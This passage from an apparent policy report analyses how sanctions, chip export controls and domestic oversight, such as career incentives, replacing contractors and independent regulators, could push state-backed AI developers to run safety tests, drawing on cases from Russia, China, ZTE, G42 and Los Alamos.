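Banks may have favoured sanctioned firms for commercial reasons. Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, examined 8,596 larger companies operating in Russia, including 650 under sanctions. New foreign borrowing by the sanctioned firms almost stopped, yet their assets shrank by 29 percent less than those of other firms. Keerati argues that the big companies turned to Russian lenders, and that this pushed up interest rates for everyone. The lenders then rationed credit and favoured the big companies,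 which looked safer in a recession. Nigmatulina doubts that market incentives did this, since the state controls most of Russian banking. The two explanations overlap, because a company is a safer borrower if the state will rescue it.

### Why the studies disagree

About a quarter of the companies in Ahn and Ludema's sample were outside Russia, and the sanctioned group included businesses linked to sanctioned Russians. Western governments could freeze those businesses' assets directly, and some had to close. Nigmatulina counts only firms based in Russia and thinks that including foreign firms made Ahn and Ludema's average effect negative.

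She also points out that Ahn and Ludema's data end in 2016, before most of the state's support had taken effect. This is probably the weaker explanation, because Keerati chose firms with accounts for 2013 to 2016 and still found a relative gain.

All three comparisons could be biased because the United States deliberately chose large, well-connected companies, and Russia might have favoured such companies during the 2015 recession even without sanctions. Nigmatulina showed that sanctioned and other firms had followed similar paths from 2012 to 2014, but that was before the recession. She also compared firms that the United States sanctioned early with those it sanctioned later, and capital still rose at about the time each was sanctioned. The recession is therefore less likely to explain the whole increase.

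Ahn and Ludema's results differ from Nigmatulina's on the average effect of sanctions, but both show that firms the government considered strategic did better than other sanctioned firms. For a state-backed developer, that shared finding matters more. Ahn and Ludema's results for foreign companies suggest that a government protects a developer's offices at home more easily than its subsidiaries abroad.

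### What shielding cost Russia

The economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling asked whether it is worth buying a bullet if your enemy can stop it with a bullet-proof vest. He answered that it depends on the price of the vest. Ahn uses this analogy to argue that sanctions on firms still hurt the government that protects them.

He estimates that the sanctions cost the targeted firms about $95 billion, and that strategic firms would have lost another $77 billion without protection. Together that is about 7.5 percent of Russia's economic output in 2013. The $77 billion estimate assumes that sanctions would have hit strategic firms as hard as others, and it does not measure what the treasury spent. Some of the spending is documented. By 2015 the government had started a programme worth about 1.4 trillion rubles to support banks that the sanctions had affected directly or indirectly.

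Sanctions hurt the wider economy as well as the treasury. Nigmatulina found that sanctioned firms already had more capital than they used well, so giving them more lowered the economy's productivity by 0.1 to 1 percent, depending on the method. If Keerati is right, smaller companies also lost access to credit. A government that does not fear its voters or small businesses may hardly notice these losses.

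The wider sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 targeted the state itself. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) reports that Western governments froze about half of the state's foreign currency reserves, and that its foreign debt was 70 percent lower at the end of 2024 than three years earlier. This shows that Russia lost access to foreign lenders, but it had borrowed little abroad before the sanctions and could still raise money at home.

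### Why goods are harder to replace than money

After 2022, Western governments also banned the export to Russia of goods that had made up 36 percent of its imports by value. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, measured the effects through the end of 2023, using customs records and the accounts of more than two million Russian firms. Nigmatulina is one of the four authors. Their November 2025 draft compares banned goods with other goods, and firms that had imported them with firms that had not:

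| Outcome | Change after the invasion |
|---|---|
| Imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them | 55 percent lower |
| Imports of the same goods from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey | Almost 150 percent higher |
| Imports of these goods from all countries | 27 percent lower |
| Revenue of firms that had relied on the banned imports | 14 percent lower |
| Revenue of such firms in science and technology | About 20 percent lower |
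| Value of the affected firms' government contracts | 31 percent lower |

A draft from August 2025 put the first figure at 62 percent, so the exact size is still uncertain.

About two thirds of the increase in imports from friendlier countries consisted of rerouted goods made in the countries that had banned their export. Through 2023, rerouting made up for only about half of the loss. Western governments have tried to close these routes. In 2026 the EU used its tool against rerouting for the first time, on Kyrgyzstan, according to the *2026 Mid Year Assessment* (2026) from KSE, a Ukrainian research institute.

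The results for government contracts are the opposite of what Nigmatulina found for the earlier period. A government that controls its banks can replace a Western loan with one in its own currency. But if no domestic firm makes a specialised machine tool, a subsidy only helps a firm bid for the few smuggled in, and a firm without the tool may be unable to deliver what the state orders.

Some of the difference probably comes from which firms were hit. The earlier sanctions named large, connected firms, while the export bans affected any importer of the goods, including many companies the government had no special reason to save. By the time of the export bans, Russia was also fighting a much larger war and had other uses for its money. The distinction between goods and finance is also not clear-cut, since Ahn found that the 2014 sanctions did far more damage in industries that depended on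 Western services, including technology as well as finance.

### How often governments change course

The sanctions did not make Russia give up Crimea, and eight years after the first sanctions it invaded the rest of Ukraine. Russia might have gone further or acted sooner without them, but nobody can observe that. Researchers have tried to judge whether targets in other cases did what the sanctions demanded, and their answers depend heavily on what they count.

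In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues scored 204 sanctions cases from one to four on how far the target's policy moved in the desired direction, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of nine or more as a success. By that standard, 34 percent of the cases succeeded. The rate was about half when the goal was a modest policy change and about 30 percent when it was a major one.

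In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of what was demanded and nothing else explained the concession better. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40 cases.

The largest recent collection of sanctions data is the Global Sanctions Data Base, which Keerati cites for its count of 1,101 programmes since the Second World War. Its creators reported in 2020 that the success rate of sanctions had risen until 1995 and fallen since.

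That database leaves out threats that governments never carried out, which is a serious omission for measuring deterrence. A government willing to give way will often do so when threatened, so imposed sanctions fall mostly on targets that have already refused. Suppose a country makes 100 threats, 40 targets give way at once, and 15 of the other 60 give way after sanctions. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 25 percent, while counting the threats as well gives 55 percent. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that most successful coercion happens at the threat stage.

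Counting threats can also exaggerate success. Much of Drezner's evidence came from American disputes over trade, labour and the environment, where less was at stake than in a war. A government that complies after a threat may have been planning to do so anyway, and private threats that failed may never be recorded.

The threat of sanctions can reduce trade. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Threat of Sanctions* that some trade with Russia declined many months before it was sanctioned, and that a wide range of trade that was never sanctioned also declined. But the sanctions were not meant to change the conduct of the companies that stopped trading.

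### Sanctions on an AI developer

Suppose the institute in the running example faces a 0.4 chance of sanctions if it skips its tests, and the sanctions would cost it 50 million euros. The expected cost is 20 million, twice the price of the tests. If its ministry would cover 80 percent of the loss, the institute expects to lose only 4 million and the ministry 16 million. The institute would then skip the tests if the decision were its own, because they cost 10 million. If the ministry paid for the tests and made the decision, it would order them as long as avoiding the three-month delay was worth less than 6 million to it.

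The threat therefore works only if the ministry notices the cost and tells the institute what to do. If the money comes from the finance ministry instead, the officials who supervise the institute may care as little as its director does. The state could even overcompensate the institute, as Russia may have done for some companies. If it paid 55 million euros for a loss of 50 million, the director would be better off under sanctions.

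Financial sanctions would have little effect on most public institutes, which are funded by grants and do not borrow abroad. Sberbank borrows and trades on a large scale, but the Russian state has already shown that it will support the bank. Both the institutes and Sberbank would find advanced chips harder to replace than loans.

A country that wants to influence a state-backed developer that does not seek profit may do better by openly threatening the developer's government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the choice between pressuring firms and pressuring their government. Pressure on individual firms works well when they depend on the country applying it, partly because each firm ignores how its own compliance weakens the others. Pressure on the government works better when the dependent firms are in a different industry from the one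 whose conduct is at issue. A laboratory that sells nothing abroad may have nothing to lose, but its government may also own an airline that needs foreign parts, and can protect the airline by ordering the laboratory to run the required tests.

Their model assumes that a government does nothing while foreigners pressure its firms. Russia did a great deal in response, which strengthens the case for dealing with the government directly. Running the tests is also a modest demand, and by Hufbauer's count sanctions achieved modest policy changes about half the time. The government would need to know that the pressure would end once it complied, as in Libya's deal with the Lockerbie families.

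## Control of chips, cloud computing and other inputs

A government that cannot make a foreign laboratory pay fines or damages can try to stop it getting what it needs to build models. The most important input is advanced chips, nearly all of which depend on American designs or equipment. A laboratory without enough chips cannot train a large model, however committed its leaders are, and extra money from its ministry helps only if someone will sell it chips. Export controls, which require a licence to supply listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers, are therefore mainly a form of incapacitation.

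Export controls also shift penalties onto chipmakers, dealers and data centre operators, which penalties can deter because they want profits and most do business in countries that can punish them. If a dealer could earn 5 million euros by diverting chips to the institute in the running example, with a 0.2 chance of being caught, a penalty above 25 million euros should deter a dealer who cares only about money. The institute's immunity does not matter here because nobody has to sue it.

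Refusing to supply chips can also deter the institute, but only if the refusal depends on what the institute does. Suppose losing American chips would cost the institute 40 million euros. If skipping the tests brings a 0.4 chance of being cut off, the expected loss is 16 million. The tests cost 10 million, so the institute runs them. If the exporting country refuses to sell chips regardless of what the institute does, the institute loses the 40 million either way and has no new reason to run the tests.

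### The American chip rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023 it has also required a licence to sell them to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

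In January 2026 the US Commerce Department loosened its rules on chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now considers export licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Sellers must certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who will use them. These conditions do not cover how the buyer tests its AI models.

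Chinese developers could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy, because the controls covered shipments of chips but not their use over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It aims to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

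Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to an organisation from China or another country under an American arms embargo. Russia is under such an embargo, so the rule covers Sberbank as well as Chinese institutes. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

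Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips would take nearly eight months to train a model like the larger Apertus, and more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which California's law begins to apply. The threshold covers a single data centre or several linked ones. A developer could stay below it by renting from several unconnected centres, but this would help more with serving users than with training a large model, which needs all the chips to work together.

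Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat targets operators that will want more Nvidia chips. The bureau also says it may impose trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

### Two blacklisted developers

The Entity List is a blacklist of particular organisations. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation any goods, software or technology under American export controls, and the Commerce Department usually refuses to grant one. Listing does not freeze an organisation's money or stop Americans from using its models, and on its own it did not stop the organisation from renting chips abroad.

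The department listed Zhipu and several subsidiaries in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March. It accused both of helping to modernise China's military.

Zhipu said the listing would have no substantial effect. City funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in the company within about three months of the listing. This resembles Russia's shielding of sanctioned firms, though the funds may have expected a profit. Zhipu released its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025 and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. That month it released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists three more major releases between February and August 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the last of them, GLM-5.3, could do many of the coding tasks from which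 American laboratories earn their money.

The Beijing Academy protested that it was a non-profit research body and demanded that the department reverse the decision. It released a new family of models in June 2025 and an image and video model that October. These models are much smaller than Zhipu's largest, so the Academy needs fewer chips and the decision probably hurt it less.

Neither developer could have got off the list by testing its models better, because the department objected to their military links. The listings, like the bans on DeepSeek on government devices, did not reward more careful conduct.

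### Suppliers, smugglers and backers

Penalties can deter suppliers even when the customer is beyond reach. Cadence, an American company that makes software for designing chips, sold about $45 million of products to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that builds supercomputers and had been on the Entity List since 2015. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million. Even if the whole $45 million had been profit, a penalty of that size would deter a company that thought it had more than about a one in three chance of paying it.

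Smugglers are harder to deter because they expect to avoid detection. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors cannot tell how many such schemes go undetected.

Large companies have more to lose. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that within days of the new rule, some data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand.

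Investors are another possible target. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of AI designed for military or intelligence use. These rules could hurt a company like Zhipu, but not an institute funded by grants, because it has no shares to sell.

In October 2026 the US State Department went further and sanctioned both Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up accused of using stolen technology, and its backer MiraclePlus, along with three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had copied more than two thousand pages of the company's confidential files on AI and founded Zhisuan in 2023, while still employed at Google. MiraclePlus is a Beijing programme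 that gives start-ups early funding in exchange for shares.

The sanctions on MiraclePlus' funds are severe on paper. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that runs sanctions, freezes the funds' property in the United States, bans their transactions through American banks and stops Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. But two of the listed funds are also known as "RMB" funds, which suggests they raise money in yuan. If so, they may have had few American dealings to lose. The sanctions may have more effect on other investors who want dollars from abroad, by warning them to ask where a founder's technology came from.

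Zhisuan's connection to the Chinese state is disputed. Ding applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government and said he would help China build internationally competitive computing power, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge later threw out the espionage counts and sentenced him to a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the decision to throw out those counts. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures. By early December it was too soon to tell whether Zhisuan or MiraclePlus had changed anything.

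### ZTE's settlement in 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, is the clearest case of a partly state-owned company yielding to pressure over its inputs. State-owned companies held a majority stake in its largest shareholder, which owned about 30 percent of ZTE. In March 2017 ZTE admitted shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended.

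The fine did not stop ZTE from deceiving the US government. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had falsely claimed to have punished 35 employees involved in the scheme, when it had paid nearly all of them full bonuses. The department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within about three weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped.

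That June, ZTE agreed to:

- pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the agreement
- replace its whole board and its senior managers
- pay for a compliance team, chosen by the Commerce Department, to work inside the company for ten years

The department lifted the ban in July but could reimpose it during those ten years.

The ban on supplies forced concessions that a fine of nearly $900 million had not, partly because the Chinese government could not make up for the missing parts with money. The case is less clear as evidence about deterrence, because ZTE lied even though it had faced the threat of a ban since the 2017 settlement. Donald Trump also intervened in May, saying that he was working with Xi Jinping to get the company back into business, so the final terms reflected negotiation between the two governments as well as ZTE's weakness.

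ZTE was also easier to pressure than a research institute. It sold products to customers who would leave if deliveries stopped, whereas an institute that loses its suppliers can keep using the chips it has. The department also told ZTE what it had to do to get its supplies back.

### G42's access on conditions

The United States offered G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, access to its technology in exchange for changes to G42's business. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and its shareholders include Mubadala, a state investment fund. G42 has helped develop Jais, a family of Arabic language models.

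American officials worried that G42 would pass technology to China. In late 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese equipment, and in early 2024 it said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also gave the American and UAE governments binding assurances about security and the responsible development of AI.

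In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. The November 2026 rule still requires a licence to send advanced chips to a group of countries that includes the UAE. It also limits how much computing power G42 can sell to Chinese customers, because the limit applies to data centres everywhere. G42 therefore has to keep meeting American conditions to get more chips.

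This type of arrangement could make a state-backed developer more careful, because G42 gains something by complying. The terms known so far mostly concern who can get the chips. The promise of responsible development is vaguer, and outsiders cannot check whether it has led G42 to test its models more thoroughly. The UAE is also an American partner that can choose between suppliers, and Washington is unlikely to offer similar terms to a Chinese military laboratory.

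### How far Chinese developers trail

The controls seem to have left China with much less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent of what was added in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because more of its chips are weaker models.

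Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes a higher estimate from a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering: 21 percent for China and 46 percent for the United States. His figures cover all computing, not just AI, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

Chinese models trail by much less than the difference in computing power might suggest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a common index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched it:

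| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind when released |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the private Beijing company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind the frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford. The lag therefore depends on much more than export controls. American laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

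Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months.

The rule on remote access could widen the gap. Unnamed people told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power completely. If each release still arrived 64 days behind, the lag would grow from about two months to eight before the next major release on a six-month schedule, or to fourteen on a one-year schedule. Smaller updates would reduce these figures. Moonshot's prediction may also be too pessimistic, since the rule leaves it some computing power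 abroad and lets data centres apply for licences.

In July 2026, Moonshot paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing power to meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). A pause like that costs a company revenue, but it would have little effect on a state institute that releases free weights, because its users run the model on their own chips.

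### Ways around the controls

Developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better methods. Zhipu says that GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that shortages and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete on kinds of progress other than model size. But American laboratories can use better methods too, and they have more chips.

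Some of Chinese developers' apparent efficiency may come from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, which takes much less computing power than starting from scratch. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot built Kimi K3 this way and used Nvidia chips covered by export controls. China's commerce ministry rejects such accusations against Chinese companies as unfounded and says that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (China Daily, 2026).

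Access to other developers' models is an input that companies can restrict without any new law. One of The Business Times' sources said Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards against distillation. The same source said the new chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, so the delay did not halt its development.

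Switching to Chinese chips is a slower way for developers to escape the controls. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. The controls also give Chinese buyers a strong reason to fund domestic chipmakers. If Huawei eventually catches up, the United States will have lost chip sales to China and will no longer have leverage from threatening to withhold chips.

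How long the controls hold also depends on American policy, which reversed course more than once in 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes Washington as choosing between strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to China, and predicts a policy somewhere between the two.

### Slower, but not more careful

A delay of a few months can be useful. For example, if a new model can help people break into computer systems, software companies have a few more months to fix the weaknesses before a foreign laboratory releases an equivalent. Having fewer chips also limits how many copies of a model a developer can run at once, and therefore what it can do with the model even after training.

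But the delayed model is no safer when it arrives. Scarce chips may even make a developer less careful, because safety tests use computing power too. Suppose computing accounts for 6 million of the 10 million euros that the institute's tests cost, and a shortage doubles the price of computing. The tests would then cost 16 million, and the penalty needed to make them worthwhile would rise from 25 million to 40 million. Leaders who already feel behind may also be less willing to accept the three-month delay.

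The exporting country could reduce these effects by licensing chips for safety testing, or by offering more chips to laboratories that do such testing. The H200 licences already require buyers to screen their customers, so the Commerce Department is willing to attach conditions to a sale. A testing condition would be harder to enforce. Officials can count chips in a data centre, but they would need the laboratory's cooperation to learn what it had tested and found.

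## Controls inside the developer's own government

The developer's own government can usually block a foreign penalty, reimburse the developer or bargain the penalty away. Unlike foreign authorities, it can also promote or dismiss the laboratory's director, hire a different operator, send inspectors or prosecute. But it usually wants the laboratory to succeed quickly, so it may be reluctant to use these controls.

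### Careers that depend on a target

China's campaign against water pollution is the best-studied attempt to influence officials through their career prospects. In 2006 the central government set a binding target to cut discharges of chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of organic pollution, by 10 percent by 2010. It gave each province a share of the cut and threatened leaders who missed their targets with demerits or removal.

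*Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2013) compares readings from 499 river monitoring stations between 2004 and 2010, some at provincial borders, where pollution is about to flow into a neighbouring province, and others inside provinces. According to the American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015), which summarises the published version, border stations averaged 12.6 milligrams of COD per litre before the change, about 70 percent more than the others. COD then fell nationwide, and it fell by about 2 milligrams more at the borders. Part of that extra fall reflects the border stations' higher starting level. If COD had fallen by a quarter everywhere, they would have dropped by about 1.3 milligrams more than the others.

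Other results suggest more clearly that career incentives mattered. COD fell faster at borders where the provincial leaders were young enough to hope for promotion. Paper mills are the largest industrial source of COD, and new ones opened further from the border stations. Levels of lead, mercury and phenol, which do more harm but were not in the target, fell no faster at the borders than elsewhere. The border result is still open to dispute, because Shen and Yang, in *The Water Pollution Policy Regime Shift and Boundary Pollution*, concluded that overall reduction targets made border pollution worse and that inspections reduced it.

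A second design relies on monitoring stations detecting only pollution from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang) compares polluting plants just upstream of a station with those just downstream, between 2000 and 2007. The upstream plants released 57 percent less COD. They also produced 24 percent less from the same inputs, mainly because they had spent money on cleaning equipment. Local officials had cleaned up the water that the central government measured. The gap in pollution and productivity appeared only after 2003, when the central government began to link officials' promotion to water readings, and only in cities whose party secretary was still young enough to be promoted.

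He and colleagues found no significant effect on state-owned plants, though their sample of such plants was small. They suggest that state-owned firms have more bargaining power with local officials. A prestigious national AI laboratory could well have the same advantage over a city or provincial regulator.

### Falsified readings

Officials who depend on a number have a reason to falsify it. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported concentrations of PM10, a kind of fine dust, rose by 35 percent immediately after China automated its air monitoring, and stayed higher. Chinese power plants reported a 13.9 percent drop in sulphur dioxide after stricter limits took effect in 2014, but satellites showed only about half that decline, according to *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*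 (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018).

Local staff still distorted pollution readings after monitoring was automated. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton into them. In 2016 the central government therefore handed nearly 1,500 air monitoring stations to six private firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other government work to the firm that ran their stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 percent. After a city signed one, its reported pollution fell while satellite measurements did not change, and officials took less action against polluters near the stations. Only cities whose leaders were still eligible for promotion behaved this way.

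Career incentives can influence an AI laboratory's director even if the ministry reimburses every fine. Suppose the director would give up 30 million euros of research for a promotion, and skipping the tests brings a 0.4 chance of losing it. The expected loss is equivalent to 12 million euros, so the director runs the tests, which cost 10 million. But superiors usually reward speed too. If testing causes a three-month delay that cuts the chance of promotion by 0.1, that adds the equivalent of 3 million to the 10 million spent on the tests, and the director skips them.

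Superiors would also need something to measure. If they counted completed tests, the director could choose easy ones. If they measured only whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, its hacking ability might get little attention, as mercury did in China's rivers.

Internal government controls are most credible in a one-party state such as China, where a single hierarchy decides careers, but only for goals that its top leaders rank above growth or winning an AI race. Ministers in most democracies have less control. In the United States, for example, contractors employ the directors of most national laboratories.

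### Replacing the operator

In the United States, replacing the contractor that runs a government laboratory is the equivalent of dismissing an official. The Energy Department has done this twice at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, and safety was a main reason both times.

The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943 and did not have to pay fines for unsafe nuclear work, so its contract was the main thing it could lose. According to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), the Department of Energy opened the contract to competition in 2003 because the university had not adequately dealt with systemic management problems. In July 2004 a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. The laboratory's director suspended work that month, partly because classified disks were missing, and staff listed more than 3,400 safety and security issues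 during the pause.

The university bid again, this time with the engineering company Bechtel, and the Los Angeles Times article *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* describes the university's victory as face-saving. The consortium took over in June 2006. It promised that all but one of the laboratory's 19 nuclear facilities would have compliant safety documents by the end of 2007, but only two had them by that November.

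More serious failures followed at Los Alamos. The laboratory's plutonium facility stopped work from 2013 to 2017 after breaches of the rules that prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction. In 2014 a waste container burst in an underground repository because workers at the laboratory had packed it with the wrong absorbent, and the repository closed for three years. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) reports that the department let the consortium's contract end in 2018, eight years before the last possible date. The next operator, Triad, consists of Battelle (a nonprofit research company), Texas A&M and the University of California. The University of California has been part of all three operators.

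Safety seems to have improved under Triad. During the shutdown, about 300 of the plutonium facility's roughly 400 studies of chain-reaction risk did not meet the rules, and Triad had nearly cleared this backlog by 2022. Managers had also begun to report their own mistakes. But in February 2021 titanium shards caught fire in a waste drum because Triad had overlooked some chemical reactions, the same kind of omission that contributed to the 2014 accident. ExchangeMonitor's *LANL contractor cited by NNSA for series of plutonium facility safety violations* (2023) reports at least four violations in 2021. A furnace caught fire in June 2026, and inspectors said the facility had seen several similar, preventable incidents in recent years, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026).

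The new operator may not deserve the credit for the gains, since the four-year shutdown had already forced changes. The lapses may be partly due to the laboratory's preparations to make many more plutonium cores for warheads, work for which the department's budget request more than doubled between 2018 and 2023.

Replacing the operator is a slow way to control an AI laboratory. Three years passed between the decision to open the contract and the first change of operator, and five between the shutdown and the second. An institute that releases a model every few months could release ten in that time. The threat of replacement also requires another organisation that could run the laboratory, and few can train advanced models. It is most credible in countries that hire outside operators and hold real competitions for the work. A government that employs the researchers itself can replace the director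 or close the institute, but closing it would end the programme the government wants.

### An outside regulator

In *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* (1977), James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued that a public agency can change a private organisation's behaviour more easily than another agency's. A company has to accept the state's authority, but an agency can dispute a regulator's authority, call on its own allies in the legislature, and appeal to a superior they share. Konisky and Teodoro's later finding that polluting public facilities were less likely than private ones to pay fines fits this argument. Earnhart and Jacobson's study fits less well, because it found that enforcement did reduce violations at public facilities.

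In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) outside the Energy Department to oversee safety at nuclear weapons sites. GAO suggests that Congress may have recognised that internal overseers would trade safety against the department's programmes. The board can investigate and make formal recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone, and the department can reject its recommendations, as it did in a case about protecting workers from radioactive tritium at the Savannah River site.

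This arrangement depended on the department's cooperation, which it mostly gave for three decades. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair retired, and by late October only one of its five seats was filled, according to Nuclear Newswire's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to make formal recommendations after a year without a quorum.

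The department then restricted what the remaining staff could see. In a July report to Congress, the board listed eight access requests that the department had refused in six months, and said its difficulties were the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). The department had cut off the board's access to a regular safety call between sites and to schedules of hazardous experiments in Nevada. The board also could not review the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at a plant in Texas. Meanwhile, the department was raising production and rewriting its safety rules. In late November, the board still lacked full access in Nevada, according to Neugeboren (2026).

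Britain gives its nuclear regulator more power over state facilities. The regulator prosecuted the state-owned company that runs the Sellafield nuclear site over poor cyber security, and in October 2024 a court fined the company £332,500. The fine was small and came from public money, but a regulator that can prosecute is harder to ignore than a board that can only write to a minister.

An AI regulator would need similar powers over public laboratories, and the government should not be able to easily dismiss its members or leave their seats empty. That independence has become harder to secure in the United States because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended removal protections for the heads of independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). Independent regulators are credible where courts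 and a legislature can make the executive obey the law. In a one-party state, the regulator and the laboratory both answer to the party, so the regulator can constrain the laboratory only as far as the party wants it to.

### Money, auditors, staff and prosecutors

A ministry can attach conditions to a grant. Suppose testing costs an institute 10 million euros, and the ministry holds back 12 million until an outside evaluator confirms that the institute has run its tests. The institute is then certain to lose more by skipping the tests than by running them, and nobody has to prove harm or collect a fine. If the institute's leaders would also give up 30 million to avoid the delay that testing causes, the ministry would have to hold back more than 40 million. This works under any political system, but the ministry has to be willing to delay a programme it is paying for.

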